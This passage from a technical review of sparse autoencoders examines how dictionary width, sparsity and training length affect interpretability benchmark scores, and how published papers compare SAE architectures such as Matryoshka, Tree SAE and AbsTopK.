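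This matters because absorption gets worse during training, as Karvonen and colleagues mention on the project's web page. Ghosh and colleagues measured the effect by keeping 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the language model's activations, giving budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. With ReLU SAEs, absorption averaged 0.098 higher at the full budget than at 5 million tokens, a difference far too consistent across their 12 configurations to be chance. With BatchTopK SAEs, it averaged 0.032 higher, but with only four configurations the difference wasn't statistically significant.

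Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK depends on training length too. At an L0 of 80 with randomly chosen activations, it was:

| Score and width | 5M tokens | 50M tokens | 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus absorption, 16k | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| 1 minus absorption, 65k | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.230 |
| SCR, 16k | 0.052 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| SCR, 65k | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.172 |

After 5 million tokens, width hardly affects the lead. The large difference between 16k and 65k appears only after the full 500 million. At an L0 of 160, SCR follows a similar pattern, but the absorption lead moves up and down without a clear trend.

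Plain SAEs apparently need time to learn the specific latents that absorb general ones, and a wide SAE has more of them to learn. If so, absorption in the 65k SAEs in both sweeps may still have been rising when training ended, and longer training could produce a larger width effect. A quick test of a new architecture with few training tokens could also miss a real reduction in absorption, because the baseline wouldn't have had time to develop the absorption that the new architecture prevents.

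Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that training used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so the table could reflect the number of steps, the variety of the data or both.

Their main conclusion is that an SAE can score well long before its latents settle. The 16k BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 80 recovered 0.979 of the loss after 5 million tokens, compared with 0.987 after 500 million. But when they matched the latents of BatchTopK SAEs one to one with those of the full-budget versions, only 2% were closely aligned after 5 million tokens (a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions), and 29% after 50 million. Quite different dictionaries can therefore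 get nearly equal scores, which is another reason not to treat a small score difference between two architectures as a difference in what they learn.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained some SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, instead of sampled at random. This gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons. For the 65k BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, the score rose from 0.838 to 0.857, a bigger change than quadrupling the width made in fully trained SAEs. But the selected data also lowered that SAE's L0 from 81 to 60, and sparser SAEs tend to score higher, so sparsity may explain part of the gain.

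### Sparsity averages, single runs and other models

SAEBench's summary chart of width averages each architecture's scores over all its SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues warn that L0 values within that range differ between architectures, and that the chart is for seeing trends with width, not for comparing architectures. Differences in L0 can affect the trends too. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' 16k ReLU SAEs fall within the range, with L0 values of 84 and 163, but only one of their 65k ReLU SAEs does, with an L0 of 107. Comparing the averages at the two widths would therefore mix a change in width with a change in sparsity. The detailed charts are better evidence than the summary because they plot each L0 separately.

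Having only one run per combination is a more serious weakness. Without repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, it is impossible to tell how much of a gap is due to chance. The large absorption gaps are probably real, since they appear in two sweeps with different training text and in the direction that theory predicts. Gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 on probing or RAVEL could be due to chance, and SCR and TPP have separate reliability problems, according to Chanin's audit.

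Each sweep also used just one layer of each model. In SAEBench's beta results, wider dictionaries were strictly worse for sparse probing at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but results at later layers were mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found broadly similar width trends in the released Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover several layers but only one architecture.

The results transfer unevenly to other language models. On Pythia-160M, Karvonen and colleagues found no SCR advantage for Matryoshka. They attribute this to the model, which may be too small to represent professions and demographics well enough for the test to work. Ghosh and colleagues' results on the same model fit that explanation. After full training, all four BatchTopK SAEs and all four Matryoshka SAEs have a negative SCR, so their order has little meaning. A negative SCR means that switching off the gender or sentiment latents made the biased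 classifier less accurate.

Absorption gives a more usable comparison on Pythia-160M. With the BatchTopK target set to 80, Matryoshka's lead grew from 0.067 at 16k to 0.168 at 65k, much as it did on Gemma-2-2B. With the target at 160, the lead went from −0.007 to 0.030. However, L0 also changed between widths. The SAEs with a target of 80 had an actual L0 of about 120 at 16k and about 270 at 65k, so even architectures that set L0 directly can miss it badly once a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

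On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs only at 65k latents. Matryoshka again led BatchTopK at an L0 of about 86, by 0.09 on absorption and 0.19 on SCR. Bussmann and colleagues found no significant differences between Matryoshka and four other designs on small models trained to play chess and Othello, where the true features of the board are known. The strong results so far come from language models with at least two billion parameters, and mostly from the widest dictionaries. Gemma-2-2B is the only model with a published sweep large enough to separate these two conditions.

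## Measurements on released dictionaries from 16k to 1M latents

The sweeps by Karvonen and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues stop at 65k latents. Training wider SAEs takes a lot of compute. At 1M latents, the encoder and decoder matrices of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B have about 4.8 billion weights, more than the language model itself. Google DeepMind and a few other groups have released SAEs at such widths, so anyone can score them without training their own.

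A released suite usually has one architecture, so it can show how width affects that architecture, but not whether one architecture's lead over another changes with width. Width is also less well isolated than in a sweep, since L0, training length and the share of dead latents may change with it. A researcher can measure L0 and count dead latents afterwards, but can't undo a difference in training length.

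### What the suites contain

Gemma Scope consists of JumpReLU SAEs. Its "width series" covers layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with widths from 16k to 1M. Each width comes with SAEs at several L0 values, so users can compare widths at similar sparsity by choosing SAEs with similar L0.

Gemma Scope 2, the suite for the newer Gemma 3 models, has a different architecture. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes its SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional Matryoshka loss, and uses widths of 16k and 262k on five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The suite labels its SAEs by target L0 as "small" (about 10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) or "big" (60 to 150), so a "big" SAE may well have only 16k latents.

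Two SAEs with the same label can differ a lot in sparsity. L0 can vary by up to 2.5-fold within the "big" label, and doubling L0 removed most of Matryoshka's absorption lead in Ghosh and colleagues' 65k SAEs. Comparing Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2 doesn't isolate the effect of the Matryoshka loss, because the two releases also use different language models.

The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used for stitching are narrower but better controlled. All eight had 300 million training tokens and the same sparsity penalty, and their L0 hardly changes in the upper half of the range:

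| Width | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The SAEs with 12,288 and 98,304 latents have the same L0, and the wider one has 22% less error. This comparison isolates the effect of width about as well as any among the released SAEs. Returns diminish as width grows. The first doubling cuts the error by 18%, partly because L0 also rises, and the last cuts it by 6%.

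### Benchmark scores up to 1M latents

Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope's width series at 16k, 65k, 131k and 1M latents. They plot each score against L0 with a separate line for each width, so they compare widths at roughly the same L0. They don't adjust for training length or dead latents.

On both language models, loss recovered and automated interpretability improve consistently with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP get worse. These trends mostly match those in their own sweep, so plain architectures keep getting worse on those last three metrics beyond 65k latents. Leask and colleagues also found that TPP generally fell with width in the GPT-2 SAEs, though not at every step, when they ablated up to 50 latents on two datasets. L0 was nearly constant across those SAEs, so a change in sparsity is unlikely to explain the decline.

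The interpretability trend is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Ghosh and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs, on the same language model, were slightly less interpretable at 65k latents than at 16k. The Gemma Scope SAEs may have been trained differently, and most of their gain may come from widths above 65k. Nobody has tested either explanation.

For unlearning, the layer matters more than the width. Scores are best at the earlier layers and close to zero at every width at the last layer tested in each model (layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B). No SAE at layer 19 can do the task, so comparing two widths only there would lead to the false conclusion that width makes no difference. Sparse probing scores rise at later layers, but Karvonen and colleagues report no general trend with width.

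### First letters at 16k and 65k

Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first-letter task, across all layers and the available L0 values. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to a linear probe's direction, then measured how well that one latent detects the letter.

L0 strongly affects the kind of mistake a latent makes. At low L0, the letter latents have high precision and low recall: they are usually right when they fire but miss many words. At high L0, they catch more words but also fire on more wrong ones. The average F1 score is highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. These ranges are averages over letters that behave differently. For example, the rare letter Z does best at the lowest L0. Chanin and colleagues warn against reading an optimal L0 from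 their charts.

An L0 of 40 is therefore near the best setting in an early layer and probably below it in a late one. Comparing two widths at the same L0 removes one difference between the SAEs, but that L0 can still suit one width better than the other.

No SAE at either width matched the linear probe. For example, the main "starts with S" latent in one 16k SAE has an F1 of 0.81. A gap is expected because the probe learns from labelled examples, but neither quadrupling the width nor tuning L0 closes it.

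Absorption rates are higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, as the proof about parent and child features suggests. Chanin and colleagues publish the rates only as charts against L0 for both widths, so the direction of these differences is clearer than their size. They saw no obvious pattern by layer, and the rates vary widely between letters.

The L0 effect may arise partly because this rate ignores partial absorption. Raising L0 makes the main latents fire on more words, so some full absorption may become partial absorption and no longer be counted. SAEBench's score includes both kinds and also improves at higher L0, so this can't fully explain the effect.

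Chanin and colleagues also ran an editing experiment, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the absorption formula. They switched off the latent for a word's true first letter, set the latent for a random other letter to its usual strength, and checked whether Gemma then named the other letter. This worked better with 16k SAEs than with 65k ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs replaced the letter to a substantial degree, but this is an average over words where the edit worked completely and words where it didn't work at all. The experiment covers many L0 values but doesn't match them exactly across widths. For instance, of the two SAEs they examine letter by letter, the 16k one has an L0 of 137 and the 65k one has an L0 of 107.

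### Probing accuracy

The evidence on probing is less consistent. Leask and colleagues tested their GPT-2 SAEs on eight datasets, with labels such as the sentiment of a product review and the language of a text. They describe the relationship between width and the accuracy of a probe on the single best latent as "complex and dataset dependent". They also plot results for a probe on the top 50 latents but don't claim a general trend. Fifty latents are 6.5% of the narrowest dictionary and 0.05% of the widest, so that probe can compensate for a great deal of splitting in a narrow SAE but less in a wide one.

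The scoring formula predicts a mixed result, because each concept has its own best width. L0 stays between 35 and 44 in these SAEs, so differences in sparsity are unlikely to explain the differences between datasets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected far more datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each probe had up to 1,024 training examples and used $k$ latents, chosen much as in SAEBench. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

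Averaged over the tasks, width was "relatively unimportant", while a higher L0 and a larger $k$ both improved the probes. Because L0 matters more than width here, comparing SAEs with different L0s could easily create a false width effect. For example, a 16k SAE with a high L0 could beat a 1M SAE with a low L0, and someone who looked only at the widths would wrongly conclude that the smaller dictionary caused the improvement.

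Neither study finds that width consistently helps or hurts. They may not describe the same situation, because an average over 113 tasks can stay flat while width helps half of them and hurts the other half. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use probes with 16 or 128 latents, which hides splitting that would badly hurt a one-latent probe. Ghosh and colleagues used a single latent, and accuracy was lower at 65k latents than at 16k in five of six comparisons. So width probably matters for the one-latent score that SAEBench emphasises, and much less for probes that use a hundred latents.

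Kantamneni and colleagues compared all the widths only with plentiful, balanced data. Their main experiments used only three widths (16k, 131k and 1M), with the highest-L0 SAE at each, so L0 was not held fixed across widths. A very wide dictionary seems most likely to cause trouble when data is scarce, because with a handful of examples some of a million latents will separate the two classes by luck. Their experiments include training sets as small as two examples, but they test whether SAE probes improve on ordinary methods, not how width affects the probes. On average, SAE probes don't improve on ordinary methods. With plentiful data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered test performance overall.

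### Feature sensitivity

A latent's description is usually based on texts that activate it, which don't show what other texts should have activated it but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collect 15 short excerpts that activate a latent, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts, and define the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a written description, so a vague one can't lower the score.

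Most of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent probably did not fail because they were poor imitations of its real examples. Human raters compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, against 83% of genuine activating texts. The comparison covers 62 failures and only latents with high interpretability scores.

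At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Tian and colleagues measured 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200. Average sensitivity is 0.92 to 0.94 at 65k latents and 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M, so the share of misses roughly doubles. Sensitivity rises slightly with L0, but it varies by at most 0.02 among SAEs at either width. A mismatch in L0 therefore can't account for the gap of about 0.07 between the two widths.

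Latents in wide SAEs also tend to fire less often, which could explain their lower sensitivity if rare latents are less reliable. Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing rates, and sensitivity still fell with width.

The sample excludes many latents, and more of them in wider SAEs. A latent stays in the sample only if at least 90% of its excerpts still activate it after being cut to about ten tokens on either side.

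| Width | Latents checked per SAE | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 65k | 2,336 | 51% |
| 131k | 2,438 | 59% |
| 262k | 2,381 | 67% |
| 524k | 2,339 | 73% |
| 1M | 2,278 | 79% |

The average at 1M thus describes about a fifth of the latents checked. Some of the others may work well but need a longer context, and some may be unreliable. If many are unreliable, the true decline is steeper than the published one. Changing the 90% cut-off didn't change the trend.

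This result also helps explain how interpretability can improve with width while other scores get worse. Suppose a latent fires on only half the mentions of watermelons. The random sequences in SAEBench's interpretability test rarely mention watermelons, so the description "watermelons" gets a nearly perfect score even though the latent misses half the mentions. In a 1M SAE, Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, of which 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

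Tian and colleagues then tested the seven SAEBench architectures at 4k, 16k and 65k on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, choosing the SAE with an L0 closest to 80. Sensitivity fell as width increased for every architecture, including Matryoshka. This is the only measurement on released SAEs that varies both width and architecture while holding L0 roughly fixed. They used about 1,000 latents per SAE before exclusions, which was too few for them to rank the architectures with confidence, although ReLU was consistently among the worst at 65k.

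Matryoshka's sensitivity declines even though its absorption, which is one way for a latent to miss cases it should catch, is very low. This is probably because the two scores measure different latents. The absorption score concerns general concepts, which the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE protect. Sensitivity is averaged over randomly chosen latents, and in the usual 65k design only 3% of latents belong to the innermost level, while 53% belong to the outermost level and are used only in the full reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore keep its general latents intact while many of its specific ones are unreliable. Measuring sensitivity separately for each level would test this.

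The exclusions complicate any comparison between architectures. At a width of 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B, the filter removed 50% of Matryoshka latents, 42% of BatchTopK latents and 25% of P-annealing latents, so the averages cover a different fraction of each dictionary.

An appendix table that appears to contradict the charts is probably mislabeled. It lists average sensitivities between 0.978 and 0.987 after filtering for every architecture and width, which would leave almost no width effect in these smaller SAEs. These numbers look like the share of shortened excerpts that activate a latent, which the filter keeps at 90% or above.

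### Whether latents survive a change of wording

Bolik and colleagues look at the whole set of latents that fire together. If each latent stands for a separate property, then "yellow shovel" should activate all the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow".

They first tested this on artificial data with known features, comparing the latents that fire on two features together with those that fire on each feature alone. They trained ReLU SAEs with 20 to 10,000 latents on 1,000-dimensional data with 500 to 5,000 features. Agreement was low for the narrowest SAEs and rose sharply as the width approached the number of features. With 5,000 features, it was already high at widths somewhat below 5,000.

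Agreement did not improve steadily with width in every setting. When Bolik and colleagues took the feature directions from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, agreement was worst at around 200 latents and better at both smaller and larger widths. They suspect that the smallest SAEs score well only because many inputs activate the same few coarse latents.

Greater width helps here, while it lowers sensitivity in Gemma Scope. The artificial features fire independently, so they lack the parent-child structure that encourages absorption. The data are also dense, with each feature firing 20% of the time, so about 1,000 of the 5,000 features are active at once. Bolik and colleagues report similar results at other firing rates in their smallest setting. L0 isn't held fixed between widths, so part of the improvement could come from a change in sparsity.

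The simple picture fails in real language models. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases that add adjectives to a noun, up to a maximum of five, and tracked which latents fired on the noun. With a 16k Gemma Scope 2 SAE from the "big" band on the smallest Gemma 3 model, 20% to 60% of the original latents typically stopped firing, and more stopped as adjectives were added.

They argue that absorption can't be the main cause, because the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 3 show much the same pattern as other kinds of SAE. But the other kinds were trained on different language models, such as GPT-2 (TopK, with 32k and 128k latents) and Mistral-7B (ReLU, with 65k latents). Every change in architecture therefore comes with a change in language model, and often in width and L0 as well. TopK SAEs also keep a fixed number of latents active, so one must turn off whenever a new one fires. A plain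 JumpReLU SAE trained on Gemma 3, with the same width and L0 as a Gemma Scope 2 SAE, would be a much better test of whether absorption is responsible.

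## Survey of published comparisons: what was held equal and at which widths

Released suites rarely contain two architectures trained on the same language model, so most claims that one architecture beats another come from papers that introduce a new architecture. Each of these comparisons requires a rule for when two SAEs count as the same size and a choice of how many sizes to compare.

### What "equal size" can mean

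Two SAEs with the same number of latents can differ in parameter count, training compute and how many of their latents ever fire. To account for such a difference, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave the ordinary ReLU baseline 50% more latents when they introduced the Gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In their experiments on one layer of Gemma-7B, they compared a Gated SAE with about 131k latents to baselines with about 197k.

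"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" made its ReLU baselines 50% wider than its Gated SAEs to equalise training compute. The Gated loss runs the decoder twice at each training step, once for the main reconstruction and once for an auxiliary one, so a step takes up to 1.5 times as much compute as it does for a ReLU SAE of the same width. Matching parameter counts instead would have made the widths almost equal, because the two parts of the Gated encoder share their weights and a Gated latent has only two more parameters than the thousands in a ReLU latent.

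| What is equal | Question the comparison answers | Baseline for a 131k Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Which design does better with a dictionary of a given length? | 131k |
| Parameters | Which design does better in a given amount of memory? | About 131k |
| Training compute | Which design should someone with a fixed budget train? | About 197k |
| Live latents | Which design does better with a given number of working latents? | Depends on how many latents die in each |

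Even equal compute can be defined in more than one way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that total training time usually grows by much less than 50%, because much of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk. Matching training time instead would give the baseline a width between 131k and 197k.

At every site tested, the Gated SAE reconstructed activations better than the wider baseline at any given L0. Its lead was larger at equal width, because extra latents improve the baseline's reconstruction. Matching compute was therefore a stricter test of reconstruction than matching width. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, the last doubling of width cut the error by 6%, so 50% more latents might cut it by 3% or 4%.

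It would be the more lenient one for absorption. In Ghosh and colleagues' sweep, increasing the width from 16k to 65k latents raised BatchTopK's absorption by 0.157 at an L0 of 80. If each doubling contributes equally, a baseline with 50% more latents would have about 0.05 more absorption from the extra width alone. Matryoshka training takes about 50% longer than ordinary training, so the same rule would compare a 65k Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of about 98k latents. That would probably increase both Matryoshka's lead on absorption and its deficit on reconstruction.

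The choice of what to hold equal matters even more for the Switch SAE, which Mudide and colleagues introduced in 2024. It divides its latents among several smaller SAEs called experts, and a router sends each activation to one of them. With eight experts, the encoder computes only about an eighth of the latents for each activation. A Switch SAE can therefore have several times as many latents as an ordinary SAE at equal compute, but at equal width it has far fewer available for each activation. Mudide and colleagues made both comparisons. The equal-compute comparison is the relevant one for someone short of GPU time, and the equal-width comparison for someone who has to read and label the latents.

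### When one latent does the work of two

Latent counts are harder to compare when the SAEs have different kinds of latents. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. One latent can then represent "male" when positive and "female" when negative. TopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs would need two latents for this, because their latents can't take negative values.

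If $u_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, its contribution to the reconstruction is

$$u_i d_i = \max(u_i, 0)\, d_i + \max(-u_i, 0)\,(-d_i)$$

The right-hand side describes a pair of ordinary latents that point in opposite directions and never fire together. An AbsTopK SAE with $n$ latents is therefore identical to a TopK SAE with $2n$ latents arranged in mirrored pairs, and both have the same L0. When Zhu and colleagues give both designs the same number of latents, AbsTopK has twice as many directions. Giving TopK twice as many latents would equalise the directions, but TopK would then have about twice as many parameters.

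This could affect SCR and TPP directly. Both scores are computed by switching off a fixed number of latents, and switching off 20 AbsTopK latents removes as many directions as switching off 40 ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute AbsTopK's better SCR to its two-sided latents capturing meaning more completely. That may be right, but a TopK SAE with twice the width and twice the ablation budget would be a useful control.

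### Matching live latents

Karvonen and colleagues suspected that dead latents had distorted their early absorption results. One way to check for this is to match the number of live latents, and *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives an example. The encoder of a variational SAE outputs a range of plausible values for each latent and draws one at random. Baker and Li hypothesised that this noise would push the dictionary towards general features.

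In an appendix, Baker and Li compare two existing SAEs for Pythia-70M, both with a nominal width of 8,192. One is an ordinary TopK SAE. The other is a variational SAE with the random draws turned off, and it has only 1,474 live latents. Having fewer live latents can raise SCR and TPP by making it easier to ablate a concept selectively, so they cut the TopK dictionary down to its 1,474 most used latents and scored it again. They also trained a new TopK SAE with exactly 1,474 latents.

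| Score, higher is better | Variational SAE, 1,474 live latents | TopK, cut down to 1,474 | TopK, trained with 1,474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | 0.203 |

With live latents matched, the variational SAE scores higher than the baseline on SCR and lower on TPP. This result comes from a single pair of SAEs, only one of which was trained with the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The two ways of making a small baseline can also give scores that are further apart than those in the table. Across eight combinations of dataset and class pair, their SCR differed by 0.075 on average, almost as much as the variational SAE's lead in the table. But the variational SAE's average lead over the eight combinations was nearly the same with both baselines.

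A researcher who wants to match live latents also has to define "live". In Baker and Li's main study, 99.3% of a TopK SAE's 2,048 latents fired at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. The SAE has about 2,030 live latents by the first standard and about 500 by the second.

Keeping more latents alive may be a real advantage of an architecture, and comparing only at equal numbers of live latents removes it. Also reporting the comparison at equal nominal width would show how much of a win comes from keeping latents alive.

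### Six recent comparisons

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice. They come from a short list of known examples, not a systematic search, so they can't show how common each practice is. The sample omits several kinds of new design, including SAEs with orthogonality penalties and Kronecker-factored SAEs.

The AbsTopK and variational SAE papers are two of the six. Two others also propose new designs. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges latents in a tree, where a child can fire only if its parent fires. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) retrains a Matryoshka SAE several times and carries over a small core of latents that matter most to the language model's predictions.

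The remaining two papers compare existing designs for a particular use. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs to see whether the more interpretable ones are also better for steering a model's output. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used eight architectures to detect illegal moves by OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. It is the only one of the six papers that doesn't use SAEBench's scores or close variants of them.

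| Study | Widths | What was matched | Baselines | L0 swept? | Ranking at more than one width? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16k | Latents, approximate L0 | All newly trained | Yes, six levels from 50 to 820 | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8k to 41k, one per language model | Latents; L0 for TopK | Retrained | For reconstruction; apparently not for SAEBench tasks | Only across different language models |
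| Baker and Li | 2,048; one pair at 8,192 | Latents, target L0; live latents for the pair | Retrained; the pair already existed | No | No |
| Martin-Linares and Ling | 65k | Latents; L0 in a control experiment | Downloaded from SAEBench | Yes, six targets from 20 to 640 | No |
| Cao and colleagues (Tree SAE) | 6k, 24k, 49k | Latents, L0 at each level | Retrained | Four levels at 24k, one at the other widths | Yes, against Matryoshka |
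| Cao, Hindupur and Ba | 8,192 | Latents, L0 within a factor of 1.42 | Five downloaded, three newly trained | Only to choose the SAEs | No |

All six papers compare SAEs with the same nominal number of latents, so none has the simple confound of comparing a narrow SAE with a wide one. But of the six, only the Tree SAE paper ranks two designs at several widths on the same language model, as Bussmann et al. and Ghosh et al. did.

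### A lead that shrinks with width

Cao and colleagues trained Tree and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small with 6,144, 24,576 and 49,152 latents. At the smallest width, the Tree SAE did better on absorption, splitting, interpretability and composition (measured by how closely each latent's direction resembles that of its nearest neighbour). At the larger widths the two designs performed about equally, and the interpretability of the four-level Tree SAE fell slightly at 49,152 latents. These results appear only in charts, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

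The Tree SAE kept its lead at every width on one score, which counts the genuine parent–child pairs among those found in an SAE. A pair is genuine if both latents' directions are among the five most similar to the child's concept. Cao and colleagues designed the score along with the architecture, and the score tests the property the tree is meant to produce.

The lead over Matryoshka shrinks with width, while Matryoshka's own lead over BatchTopK on absorption grows. The whole change can't be attributed to width, because Cao and colleagues also raised L0 from 8 to 32 to 64 to keep about 0.13% of the latents active at every width. That choice is reasonable, since it keeps the average firing rate constant, but a higher L0 normally reduces absorption while greater width increases it, so the results combine both effects.

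The match between the two designs was also poorest at the width where the Tree SAE won. In the four-level versions, Cao and colleagues measured how many latents were active at each level of the Matryoshka SAE and gave the Tree SAE the nearest suitable whole numbers:

| Average active latents at each level | Matryoshka | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 6k latents | 5.25, 0.41, 0.89, 1.45 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
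| 49k latents | 51.30, 3.37, 5.22, 4.11 | 51, 4, 5, 4 |

At 6k, the Tree SAE's second level has more than twice as many active latents as Matryoshka's. At 49k, the two differ by no more than a fifth at any level. Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two-level versions match well even at 6k (5.80 and 2.20 against 6 and 2), and Cao and colleagues describe the advantage as general to Tree SAEs.

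Dead latents may also affect the results. Cao and colleagues list a high number of them as a limitation of their design. These dead latents would make a Tree SAE effectively narrower than a Matryoshka SAE of the same nominal width, which could improve its absorption score and worsen its reconstruction. Repeating the comparison at the same L0 for all three widths, and counting live latents, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

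### Widths that change with the language model

Zhu and colleagues also tested several widths, but each belongs to a different language model. They made every dictionary 16 times as long as the activation vector and set $k$ to about a tenth of that vector's length. AbsTopK beat TopK on SCR in all eight comparisons, two layers for each model:

| Language model | Latents | Active latents (k) | AbsTopK's SCR lead at two layers |
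|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 51 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 76 | 0.04, 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36,864 | 230 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40,960 | 256 | 0.09, 0.05 |

AbsTopK's average SCR lead rises from 0.05 in the narrowest dictionary to 0.07 in the widest. The table provides almost no evidence about the effect of width, however, because the language model and $k$ also change in every row. The lead also differs by up to 0.04 between two layers of the same model, which is more than the whole rise. The table is decent evidence that the lead appears in several models.

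The other scores don't fully support Zhu and colleagues' claim that AbsTopK outperforms both baselines across all the tasks. Excluding unlearning, AbsTopK beats TopK in 34 of 40 comparisons, ties one and loses five. TopK has less absorption at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example. The unlearning results are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues subtract the score from 1, although a higher score already means better unlearning in SAEBench. If they started from SAEBench's usual output, their unlearning ranking is reversed.

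### What a single width leaves open

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with five architectures at six L0 levels on three language models, all at a dictionary width of 16k. They found a weak relationship between an SAE's interpretability and how well its latents steer the model, with a rank correlation of 0.30. They checked whether this relationship depended on architecture, L0 or language model, but did not check whether it depended on width.

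The L0 results suggest that width could matter too. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 SAEs. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how many latents fire. It is unknown whether it also depends on the total number of latents, so the 0.30 shouldn't be assumed to hold for SAEs with 4k or 65k latents.

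In the OthelloGPT study, Cao, Hindupur and Ba compared eight SAE designs at similar L0. The designs' default settings gave L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so they picked a version of each with an L0 near 219, and the final eight ranged from 184 to 260. Their detector measures how far the latent values move from one turn to the next, and it worked best with the Gated SAE. With that SAE, when given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the same method on the raw activations.

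They gave width much less attention. Feature splitting could plausibly affect the detector, because a wider SAE might switch from one specific latent to another where a narrower SAE would keep the same general latent active. They selected their SAEs from the half of a 516-SAE grid with 8,192 latents each. The other half presumably had a different width and could have provided a second ranking with little or no new training.

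Martin-Linares and Ling report that their distilled SAE improves on Matryoshka at a width of 65k, mainly on absorption and RAVEL, though its interpretability drops sharply at the lowest L0 values. It has a core of 197 latents, which are exempt from the sparsity limit in the main version. At a target L0 of 320, the limit on the other latents falls only to 319, and up to 197 core latents can fire in addition. Martin-Linares and Ling account for this by plotting scores against measured L0 and training a control in which the limit covers every latent. The control shows similar trends.

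Width is a bigger gap in the evidence. The core makes up 0.3% of a 65k dictionary but would make up 4.8% of a 4k one, so the method might behave quite differently at the smaller width. Compute isn't matched either if the search for the core is counted. That search took seven training runs of 500 million tokens each, so the first SAE takes as much compute as eight ordinary ones. Later SAEs can reuse the core, which lowers the average for the six SAEs in the benchmark to about 2.2 runs each. The extra compute therefore matters little to someone who plans to train many SAEs on the same layer, but it is a real drawback for someone who needs only one.

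Some results from a single width would probably hold at other widths. With random sampling turned on, Baker and Li's TopK version of the variational SAE explained at most 75% of the variance in their noise tests, compared with 90% for an ordinary TopK SAE. They used 2,048 latents throughout, but the effect of width would have to be unusually large to reverse a gap of 15 percentage points, whereas a much smaller effect could reverse a lead of one or two points.

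### Retrained and downloaded baselines

Downloading a baseline saves compute and lets several papers compare their designs with the same SAE. But it limits them to widths somebody has already trained, and small differences in training code can look like differences between architectures.

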